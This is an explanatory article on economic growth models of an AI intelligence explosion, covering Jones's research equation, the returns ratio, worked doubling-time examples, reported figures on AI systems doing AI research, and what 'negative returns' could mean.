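# Can returns to AI capability investment turn negative? Growth models of an intelligence explosion and their assumptions

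## How AI research by AI creates a feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this process, using equations that come largely from the study of economic growth, to work out whether it would make AI progress speed up, hold steady or fade. In most of these models the outcome depends on returns, meaning how much improvement a laboratory gets for the research it puts in. Each round of progress makes the next one quicker if returns hold up as systems improve, but progress slows if returns fall far enough, no matter how many AI researchers are at work. Whether returns could turn negative depends partly on what one counts as a return.

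### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what design principles they would use.

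Good does not specify how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, so his premises allow improvement either to level off or to accelerate. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before (5 points, then 2.5, and so on), every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. If each machine instead designs a successor that scores 10% higher, the scores run 110, 121, 133 and so on, and the 25th successor passes 1,000.

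Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this gap as the central open problem and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. To show how much depends on the size of the return, Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to k further neutrons. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky used the reactor only as a simple case of reinvestment and did not claim that AI should behave the same way.

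### Once round the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 10,000 copies of its current model as research agents, programs that write code and launch experiments for hours with little supervision. After a year, the agents find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, so the same machines can now run 20,000 agents. If the next halving takes the same amount of work, they finish it in six months. If it takes twice the work, because the easy savings have gone, they need a year again. If it takes three times the work, they need eighteen months, and the loop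 is slowing down even though the workforce has doubled. The example assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much work, which is optimistic because researchers often duplicate each other's efforts. Growth models summarize the balance between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of the research in a single number, the returns ratio.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can match expert researchers at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

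Feedback loops like this existed before AI. For example, faster chips run better chip-design software, which engineers use to design even faster chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may differ in how much of the work the technology itself contributes to its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several places where AI can enter the loop: chip design, the efficiency of pretraining (the long first phase of training on general data), the fine-tuning of a model's own weights, and changes to its harness (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools).

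### Returns, elasticity and growth

Economists distinguish three measures of return. The total return is what a given amount of research effort yields. The average return is that total divided by the effort, and the marginal return is what one more unit of effort adds. Suppose ten teams would raise a system's test score by 100 points in a year, and twenty would raise it by 150. Going from ten teams to twenty lowers the average return from 10 points per team to 7.5, and the marginal return on the extra ten teams is 5 points per team. Returns are diminishing, but the total return is still higher with twenty teams.

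Progress can continue despite diminishing returns, as it has in most technologies for decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite findings that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. The AI loop differs because progress itself would supply the additional researchers.

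The standard measure of such relationships is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If the pace of discovery has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, then 1% more researchers make discovery 0.5% faster, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. Elasticities multiply along a chain. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more efficient algorithms raise the capability of AI systems, and more capable systems find algorithmic improvements faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% gain in efficiency raised capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raised the pace of improvement by 0.8%. A 1% gain in efficiency would then raise the pace of improvement by 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues add to this the direct effect of past discoveries on the difficulty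 of making new ones.

A growth rate is the increase over a period as a share of the level at the start, so a rise from 50 to 55 in a year is growth of 10%. Growth models track a capability level, A, and relate the speed at which A rises to the height it has already reached. The most common form is

dA/dt = kA^q

where dA/dt is the speed of improvement, k is a constant, and q is the growth exponent. The exponent is itself an elasticity: when A rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about q per cent. The table follows three systems that all start at 100 and all improve at first by 20 points a year.

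| Year | Linear (q = 0) | Exponential (q = 1) | Hyperbolic (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 2 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 3 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 4 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 4.9 | 198 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

On the linear path, the system gains 20 points every year whatever its level, so its growth rate halves between year 0 and year 5 as the level doubles. On the exponential path, the growth rate is constant. On the hyperbolic path, the growth rate rises with the level, reaching five times its starting value by year 4, and the level becomes infinite at year 5. Values of q between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear and slower than exponential. After one year, the three systems are at 120, 122 and 125, close enough that a noisy test could fail to distinguish them.

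According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, people who use equations in which growth reaches infinity in finite time generally expect them to stop matching reality before growth becomes near-vertical. They claim only that a hyperbola may fit a substantial part of the growth. Researchers also use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which could happen without capabilities ever approaching infinity.

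### Software and hardware, efficiency and capability

A developer can improve its AI through hardware, by getting more or better chips, or through software, by improving the algorithms, code, training data and working methods it uses on its existing chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved system to work on further research almost at once, whereas new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would be a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress driven by better software, with computing hardware and human labour held fixed.

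Software can improve by becoming more efficient or more capable. Greater efficiency means doing the same work with less computing power, while greater capability means doing things that earlier systems could not do at all. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency gains like this would let a company train or run many more models at GPT-2's level, but no single one could do any new kind of work.

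Efficiency and capability are connected, since a developer can use the computing power it has saved to train a stronger model, but how closely is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that efficiency keeps accelerating while capability does not, for instance because models reach a hard ceiling. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly suggests that, with present methods, even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at tasks whose results no algorithm can cleanly score. Many recent growth models let A stand for efficiency, so they describe what that paper calls an "efficiency explosion".

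Their choice is practical because efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of computing power saved, while capability has none. For example, the ratings of chess programs have risen in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, where equal steps multiply a player's odds of winning by equal factors. Someone who measured the odds themselves would report exponential progress from the same games. A claim that capability is accelerating or slowing can therefore depend as much on the choice of scale as on how the machines perform.

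### How much AI research AI does now

The best evidence on how much of the loop already runs on AI labour comes from the companies building it. Anthropic began publishing an index of research automation in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by the company's own count, its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did not reach the top level, full autonomy, in any of it.

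Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. To reach this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI assess AI's work and the lack of any standard method.

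The Business Standard article *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises later figures from an amended filing for Anthropic's share offering. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. These figures measure how much code is written, and 45 times the code probably yields less than 45 times the improvement in a laboratory's next model.

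On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI added that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its usage figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

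OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with success rates for tasks of different lengths. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working on their own completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. Without help, agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers delegate.

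The same report has some evidence on where ideas come from, which matters more to the loop than who writes the code. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

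No outsider has audited most of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The share of tasks that AI leads also does not directly show how much it speeds up research. An agent that leads a quarter of the work may save a laboratory a lot of time or very little, depending on what is holding up the other three quarters. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

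## The growth equation and the parameter that decides its outcome

In the power law dA/dt = kA^q, the exponent q determines whether growth speeds up, holds steady or fades, while the constant k only sets the time scale. When A doubles from 200 to 400, it has to increase by twice as much as when it doubled from 100 to 200, and at each matching point (300 instead of 150, for example) it grows 2^q times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^q, or 2^(1−q), times as long as the first, and the same ratio holds for every later pair of consecutive doublings.

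Each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last when q = 1.39, and 4 times as long when q = −1. The table gives these doubling times in years for systems that all start at 100 and initially improve by 20 points a year.

| q | From 100 to 200 | From 200 to 400 | From 400 to 800 | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.39 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
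| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| −1 | 7.5 | 30 | 120 | 4 |

### Solving the equation

To find the level at any given time, divide both sides of the equation by A^q and integrate, which means adding up all the small changes since the start. For any q other than 1, the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−q) + (1−q)kt]^(1/(1−q))

where A₀ is the starting level. For q = 1 the solution is the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt), and every doubling takes the same time.

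When q is above 1, the term (1−q)kt is negative, so the quantity in square brackets shrinks over time. A becomes infinite when that quantity reaches zero, at time A₀^(1−q)/((q−1)k). Infinitely many doublings fit into this time because each is shorter than the last by a constant factor. At q = 2, they take 2.5 years, 1.25 years, 0.6 years and so on, for a total of 5 years. At q = 1.39, the total is about 13 years. Accelerating growth implies a date at which A becomes infinite only for power laws. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives other equations in which growth accelerates but A remains finite at every date.

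At q = 0.5, the system in the table follows A = (10 + t)², so it grows quadratically over time. At q = 0, it grows linearly.

When q is below 0, the yearly gain itself shrinks as the level rises. The system with q = −1 improves by 20 points a year at a level of 100, by 10 at 200 and by 5 at 400. It follows A = √(10,000 + 4,000t), which reaches 300 after 20 years and 640 after a century. A still rises throughout, because A^q is positive for every positive A, even when q is negative (400 to the power of −1 is 1/400). Given enough time, it passes any level. A negative exponent therefore means that progress keeps slowing, not that systems get worse. For A to fall, k would have to be negative, or the equation would need a separate term for losses.

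### Jones's research equation

The power law by itself gives no reason to expect one value of q over another. Most recent models find a reason in an equation from the economics of innovation. Many growth models of the early 1990s, including an influential one by the economist Paul Romer, had a property called scale effects: if a country doubled its number of researchers, its growth rate would go up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this prediction, and he modified Romer's model to fit the record. With R for research effort, his equation is

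dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The other two parameters, λ and β, each represent a way research can have diminishing returns.

The duplication parameter, λ, is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to the number of researchers working at the same time. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. One cause is the patent race, in which several firms run parallel programmes and only the first to finish produces anything new.

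The difficulty parameter, β, measures how much harder progress gets as a field advances. Economists call this the fishing-out effect, because researchers catch the easy ideas first. With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. In the earlier example of a company whose 10,000 agents look for ways to halve the cost of running their own model, β is 0 if every halving takes the same work, 1 if each takes twice the work of the one before, and about 1.58 if each takes three times the work.

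As the field advances, a single researcher adds more points to A each year if β is below 1 (0.5, for example) and fewer if β is above 1 (2, for example). Even when β is 0.5, the points added each year are a shrinking percentage of A.

If the number of researchers never changes, R^λ is constant and Jones's equation becomes the power law with q = 1 − β. Any positive β then makes growth slower than exponential. To keep the growth rate steady, R has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. When R grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If λ/β is 0.5, for example, a research workforce that expands by 2% a year sustains technological growth of 1% a year. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, which economists usually treat as determined outside the model.

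### Closing the loop

AI changes the outcome of Jones's equation because AI systems can supply the research effort themselves. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power. A developer with an amount of computing power C can then run research labour of

R = C × A

Putting C × A in place of R in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

As long as C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and can take the place of k. The equation is again a power law, now with

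q = 1 + λ − β

The extra AI researchers add λ to the exponent that a fixed human workforce would give. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means their contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

How well the step from A to research labour is justified depends on which of two kinds of efficiency distinguished by Chan and colleagues A measures. If A measures inference efficiency, the amount of work a finished model does with a given amount of computing power, then R rises in proportion to A almost by definition. If A measures training efficiency, doubling it gives a developer a more capable model rather than more copies. To keep the equation, Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable.

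Many papers state the condition for acceleration in terms of the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles. The ratio comes from Jones's equation before the loop closes. Collecting the terms in A on one side and adding up the changes over time shows that, once A is many times its starting level, A^β is proportional to the running total of R^λ. If research effort had been twice as large in every year, that total would be 2^λ times as large and A would be 2^(λ/β) times as high, which is λ/β doublings.

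Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the condition r > 1 for a fully automated research process on a fixed stock of computing power. If r is above 1, a given percentage improvement in software leads to a larger percentage improvement in the next round, and if r is below 1, it leads to a smaller one. The paper calls these cases "foom" and "fizzle", labels borrowed from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

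The exponent and the ratio are connected by the formula

q − 1 = β(r − 1)

If β is positive, q is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Away from that threshold, the two numbers generally differ unless β equals 1. The table compares them for λ = 1.

| β | Work for each doubling relative to the last | q | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.35 |
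| 0 | 1 | 2 | undefined | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3.1 | 8.6 | −1.1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

A negative q and a negative r mean almost opposite things. When q is negative, r is small but still positive, and progress slows severely. A negative r requires a negative β, which means ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Progress then accelerates faster than in any other row. Someone who reads "r is negative" without knowing which quantity r stands for could get the conclusion backwards.

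The exponent and the ratio are easy to confuse because authors use the letter r for both. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. In the papers by Epoch AI and by Chan and colleagues, r is the ratio, λ/β. An r of 0.5 therefore means growth in proportion to the square of time in the first paper, but linear growth in the others when λ = 1.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply, because the formula above multiplies r − 1 by β. For example, two fields could both have r = 2. If β is 0.5 in the first, q is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.1 in the second (so that λ is 0.2), q is only 1.1 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long.

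### Measuring how much harder ideas get

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements of β. It compares research effort with the progress it produced in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. Its most famous example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

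The chip figure gives a rough value of r. Chip density has doubled about every two years, or some 20 times over four decades, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Dividing 20 doublings of density by about four doublings of research effort gives an r close to 5, and if λ is 1, β is about 0.2. Each doubling of density took only about 15% more work than the one before, but over 20 doublings those increases compounded to 18-fold.

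Returns were far lower for the US economy as a whole. Epoch AI quotes an r of about 0.32 from the same study, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1. Each doubling of productivity would then take 8.6 times as much research as the last. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation, it got a median r of 0.25, which corresponds to a β of 4. With returns this low, each doubling of technology would take longer than the last, even if the research workforce doubled every time technology did.

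The value of β depends on how progress is measured, so these numbers don't show that ideas about chips are fifteen times easier to find than ideas in general. If chips were measured by the number of components along one edge instead of the number in a given area, the same history would contain 10 doublings instead of 20, because the first number is the square root of the second. The value of r would then drop to about 2.4, and β would rise to about 0.4. Economists can choose any measure, but in the AI loop the threshold at r = 1 applies only if A is measured so that doubling it doubles the effective number of researchers.

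A second reason not to apply the chip figure to AI is that, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. Adding labour alone gives a lower return than adding all inputs together, so r for a software-only loop should be lower than r for total research spending.

### How fast progress could accelerate

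Chan and colleagues used the equation to estimate how quickly an AI research loop might speed up. They set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. Since λ − β is 0.39, q is 1.39. Because β is almost exactly 1, r is also about 1.39.

The growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

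To convert doublings into months, one needs the length of the first. Chan and colleagues used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency at today's pace. They rounded up to nine doublings, which last roughly 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. The sum is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, an AI developer would make as much progress in about five weeks as it makes in a year today. Without any acceleration, 8.5 doublings would take 38 months. The loop cuts that time by a little more than half, and most of the speedup comes near the end. In the equation, A becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the calculation ends, so the model cannot be right for much longer than that.

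All these dates move in proportion to the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect a developer with fully automated research to have orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today, and so to start at a much faster pace. If the first doubling took one month, the tenfold speed-up would come after about four months. They also cite an older Epoch AI estimate that language models' training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Starting from that pace, the speed-up would take about two and a half years.

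The value of λ is more doubtful than the starting pace. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies that researchers help one another far more than they get in one another's way. This is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of λ, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives 1 as its upper limit. With λ lowered to 1 and β still at 1.01, q falls to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears.

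That test is too harsh, however. When researchers estimate these parameters from average growth rates, the data mainly determine the ratio λ/β, because in steady growth the ratio equals the growth of A divided by the growth of R. Setting λ = 1 therefore requires lowering β to about 0.72 to match the same history. With those values q is 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Growth still accelerates, but the forecast moves by half a year because of λ, which the data hardly constrain on its own.

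### The assumptions behind the equation

The route from Jones's equation to a date for a tenfold speed-up depends on six assumptions.

- AI does all of the research. Eth and Davidson have in mind systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. If people still do some of the work, research effort rises less than in proportion to A. Suppose 1% more AI labour added only 0.5% to total research effort. The exponent would then be 1 + 0.5λ − β, which is 0.69 with the values that Chan and colleagues used, and progress would slow down.

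- Computing power stays fixed, and research uses it only to run AI researchers. The first half of this assumption is cautious, since developers will almost certainly keep buying chips while the loop runs. The second half is generous. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does little to reduce that need.

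- The parameters λ and β stay constant. In the worked example they have to hold while A rises about 370-fold. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have checked equations of this type only against growth of a few per cent a year, and r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

- A single number describes how good AI is. In reality a developer improves training efficiency, inference efficiency and capability at different rates, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. The estimates of r for AI research come from training efficiency, while the size of the AI workforce depends most directly on inference efficiency.

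- More copies can make up for lower quality. The equation treats a doubling of efficiency as worth twice as many researchers, whatever those researchers are capable of. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one, however. In that case the model exaggerates what extra copies achieve and understates the value of a gain in capability.

- Each improvement feeds back at once. The equation puts every gain in A to work in research at the moment it appears, as if AI systems improved continuously and not from one version to the next. In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A large training run today can take three months or more.

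## What it would mean for returns to be negative

In the standard growth equation, capability, A, never falls, even when the exponent q is negative. So anyone who expects returns to AI research to turn negative must mean either something milder than falling capability or something the equation has no term for. "Negative returns" could mean at least five things.

| Meaning | Test | What happens to A |
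|---|---|---|
| Falling growth rate | With computing power and human labour fixed, A grows by a smaller percentage as it rises (q below 1; in the standard model, r below 1) | Rises more slowly than an exponential |
| Shrinking gains | Under the same conditions, A gains fewer points a year as it rises (q below 0) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Harmful effort | From the same starting point, more research effort leaves A lower at the end | Ends lower than it would have with less effort, but may still rise |
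| Loss to the investor | The gain in A is worth less to the developer than it cost | Rises |
| Harm to society | The gain in A leaves people as a whole worse off | Rises |

Shrinking gains always lower the growth rate, because a smaller gain on a higher level is a smaller percentage. But the growth rate can fall even when gains don't shrink. At q = 0.5, for example, a system that gains 20 points a year at a level of 100 gains 40 a year at 400, so its growth rate falls from 20% to 10%.

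A system with shrinking gains may improve too slowly for anyone to notice. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists an equation with an exponent of −999, whose solution still passes every level eventually. But each doubling takes 2^1000 times as long as the one before, so in practice the system has stopped improving. Ord notes that the growth never ends because the equation is a power law, and that more flexible equations allow growth to level off completely.

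Extra research effort is harmful if a system would improve less with it than without it over the same period. In an earlier example, ten teams would raise a system's test score by 100 points in a year and twenty teams would raise it by 150. If thirty teams would raise it by only 140, the last ten teams have a marginal return of −1 point each, even though the score still rises over the year.

Jones's equation cannot produce this result as long as λ is positive, because more effort then always speeds up progress. Even with a negative λ, extra researchers would only slow progress, not reverse it. Growth models built on the equation therefore rule out harmful effort by assumption, so their results are not evidence that it never happens.

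Sceptics of recursive self-improvement often have diminishing returns in mind, which is a weaker claim than negative returns. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, predicts that loss and repetition will increase as developers put more agents and computing power on a problem. Repetition by itself only makes returns diminish. If nine out of ten new agents repeat existing work, the tenth still adds something. Returns would be negative only if the new agents did damage.

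The two remaining meanings depend on value, which A does not measure. A developer that spends $2 billion on an improvement and earns $1.5 billion from it has a net return of −$500 million, even though its system improved. An improvement could also make money for its developer but leave society worse off, if it harms people who have no part in the sale.

### One case, two signs

The same research process can have a negative q and a positive r, as in the last row of the earlier table comparing the two. If λ = 1, β = 3, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, then q is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and r is 1/3. The negative q means that yearly gains in A shrink as A grows, here by half each time A doubles.

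The positive r means that more research still increases capability. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that r is measured per doubling of cumulative effort, because today's technology depends on all the research done so far. Doubling a company's staff overnight would not make its technology twice as good the next morning. With r = 1/3, doubling the cumulative effort multiplies A by the cube root of 2, a gain of 26%.

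More effort also helps at every level. The earlier system with q = −1 takes 7.5 years to go from 100 to 200. With twice the computing power, it would reach about 265 in the same time. A q of −1 is therefore not by itself a reason for a developer who wants a more capable system to stop buying computers.

A second source of confusion is that people sometimes measure returns by their distance from 1, the value of r that separates acceleration from slowdown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that each additional 1 per cent of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, changes the growth rate of A by about r − 1 per cent. Here r is 1/3, so the growth rate falls by about two thirds of a per cent. One could therefore report the same ratio as a positive return of 1/3 or a negative return of −2/3.

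### When ideas get easier to find

A negative r is a different matter from a negative r − 1. It occurs when β is negative, and the ratio then loses its usual meaning. Adding up the changes in Jones's equation over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (running total of R^λ)

When β is positive, the starting level A₀ eventually hardly matters, which is why r can measure doublings. When β is negative, the last term is also negative, so A^β shrinks as the work accumulates. With a negative exponent, a smaller A^β means a larger A, and A becomes infinite when A^β reaches zero.

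Suppose λ = 1 and β = −0.5, so that r = −2. A fixed team of human researchers starts at 100 and at first gains 20 points a year. In this case the equation becomes

1/√A = 0.1 − 0.01t

where t is the time in years. The team reaches 278 after four years and 2,500 after eight, and A becomes infinite after ten. Doubling the cumulative effort from four years to eight multiplies A by nine, which is a little over three doublings. Doubling it from 4.5 years to nine multiplies A by 30, or nearly five doublings. Every one of these returns is positive and they keep getting larger. The value −2 does not describe any of them.

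Applying the rule "progress accelerates if r is above 1" would lead to a wrong prediction of a slowdown here, because progress accelerates even without help from AI. Comparing λ with β directly avoids the error, since λ = 1 is greater than β = −0.5. This problem rarely arises in published models. Tadepalli and Ord both restrict β to positive values, so r cannot be negative in their equations.

### "Negative" as "not self-sustaining"

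In informal discussion, people often call a loop "negative" when it fails to keep itself going, as in the comments on *Evidence on recursive self improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong post. The post's parameter k comes from Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor and is unrelated to the constant k in the power law. It is the number of units of intelligence that a system gains as a result of gaining one unit. According to the post, k above 1 would lead to an explosion, and k below 1 would lead to a "fizzle" in which intelligence approaches a maximum.

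One participant in the discussion wrote that what matters about returns to intelligence is "whether they are positive or negative around current or near-future ML models", and then restated this as whether such models can improve themselves to superintelligence. "Negative" here must mean a k below 1, not below 0.

Suppose k is 0.9 and a system gains 10 points. That gain leads to 9 more points, then 8.1, and so on, for a total of 100. The returns are "negative" in the sense used on the forum, but the total gain is ten times the original and no round has made the system worse.

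The forum model's threshold, k = 1, is also not equivalent to r = 1 in the growth equation. If k is 1 and every round takes the same time, each round adds the same number of points, so growth is linear. At r = 1, growth is exponential. The forum model has a ceiling when k is below 1 (100 points above the start in the example), but the power law that applies when r is below 1 has none, so "r is below 1" is a much weaker claim than "k is below 1".

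The post argues that k is probably below 1 if developers only make models bigger. Its evidence is scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's prediction error and the computing power and data used to train it. The error falls slowly, so each equal improvement takes much more computing power and data than the last. But the post acknowledges that its conclusion depends on how much a lower error helps to obtain more computing power. A small reduction in error might help research a lot or very little, and scaling laws alone don't show which.

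### How the choice of scale changes the sign

The sign of q can also change when nothing about the machines does. Suppose two analysts follow the same AI systems. One records A, and the other records

B = A^s

where s is some positive number. Both agree on which systems are better. By the chain rule of calculus, the speed at which B rises is

dB/dt = sA^(s−1) × dA/dt

If dA/dt = kA^q, this becomes skA^(q+s−1). Replacing A with B^(1/s) then gives

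dB/dt = skB^(1 + (q−1)/s)

The second analyst therefore finds an exponent of 1 + (q − 1)/s. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.25, the exponent is 1 − 0.5/0.25, or −1. The table shows such a system over 30 years. B is multiplied by a constant so that both measures start at 100, which does not affect the exponent.

| Year | A | Gain in A per year | Growth rate of A | B | Gain in B per year | Growth rate of B |
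|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 141 | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 173 | 2.9 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 1,600 | 80 | 5% | 200 | 2.5 | 1.3% |

The first analyst reports that yearly gains have quadrupled, and the second reports that they have halved. Both are right about their own measure.

They do agree that the growth rate is falling. The new exponent is above, equal to or below 1 whenever q is, so the threshold at 1 does not move. The threshold at 0 does, because the new exponent is 0 when q = 1 − s. Any q below 1 gives a negative exponent if s is small enough, and any negative q gives a positive exponent if s is large enough. For example, with s = 4 an exponent of −1 becomes 0.5. A report of shrinking gains is therefore informative only if a point means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

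The returns ratio, λ/β, also depends on the scale, as the chip figures showed. Switching from A to B divides β by s, so the ratio becomes s times as large. In the case where λ = 1 and β = 3, an analyst who recorded the cube of A would find β = 1 and λ/β = 1, apparently on the threshold for acceleration. But that threshold assumes that doubling the measure doubles the number of AI researchers, and doubling the cube of A raises their number by only 26%.

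Tadepalli handles this by adding a parameter, η, the percentage by which AI research labour rises when the technology level rises by 1% and computing power stays fixed. The ratio to compare with 1 is then λη/β. If the analyst records the cube of A, η is 1/3 and the ratio is again 1/3. Tadepalli concludes that, because the level of technology "has no natural units", analysts can estimate combinations such as λη/β from data but not the separate parameters.

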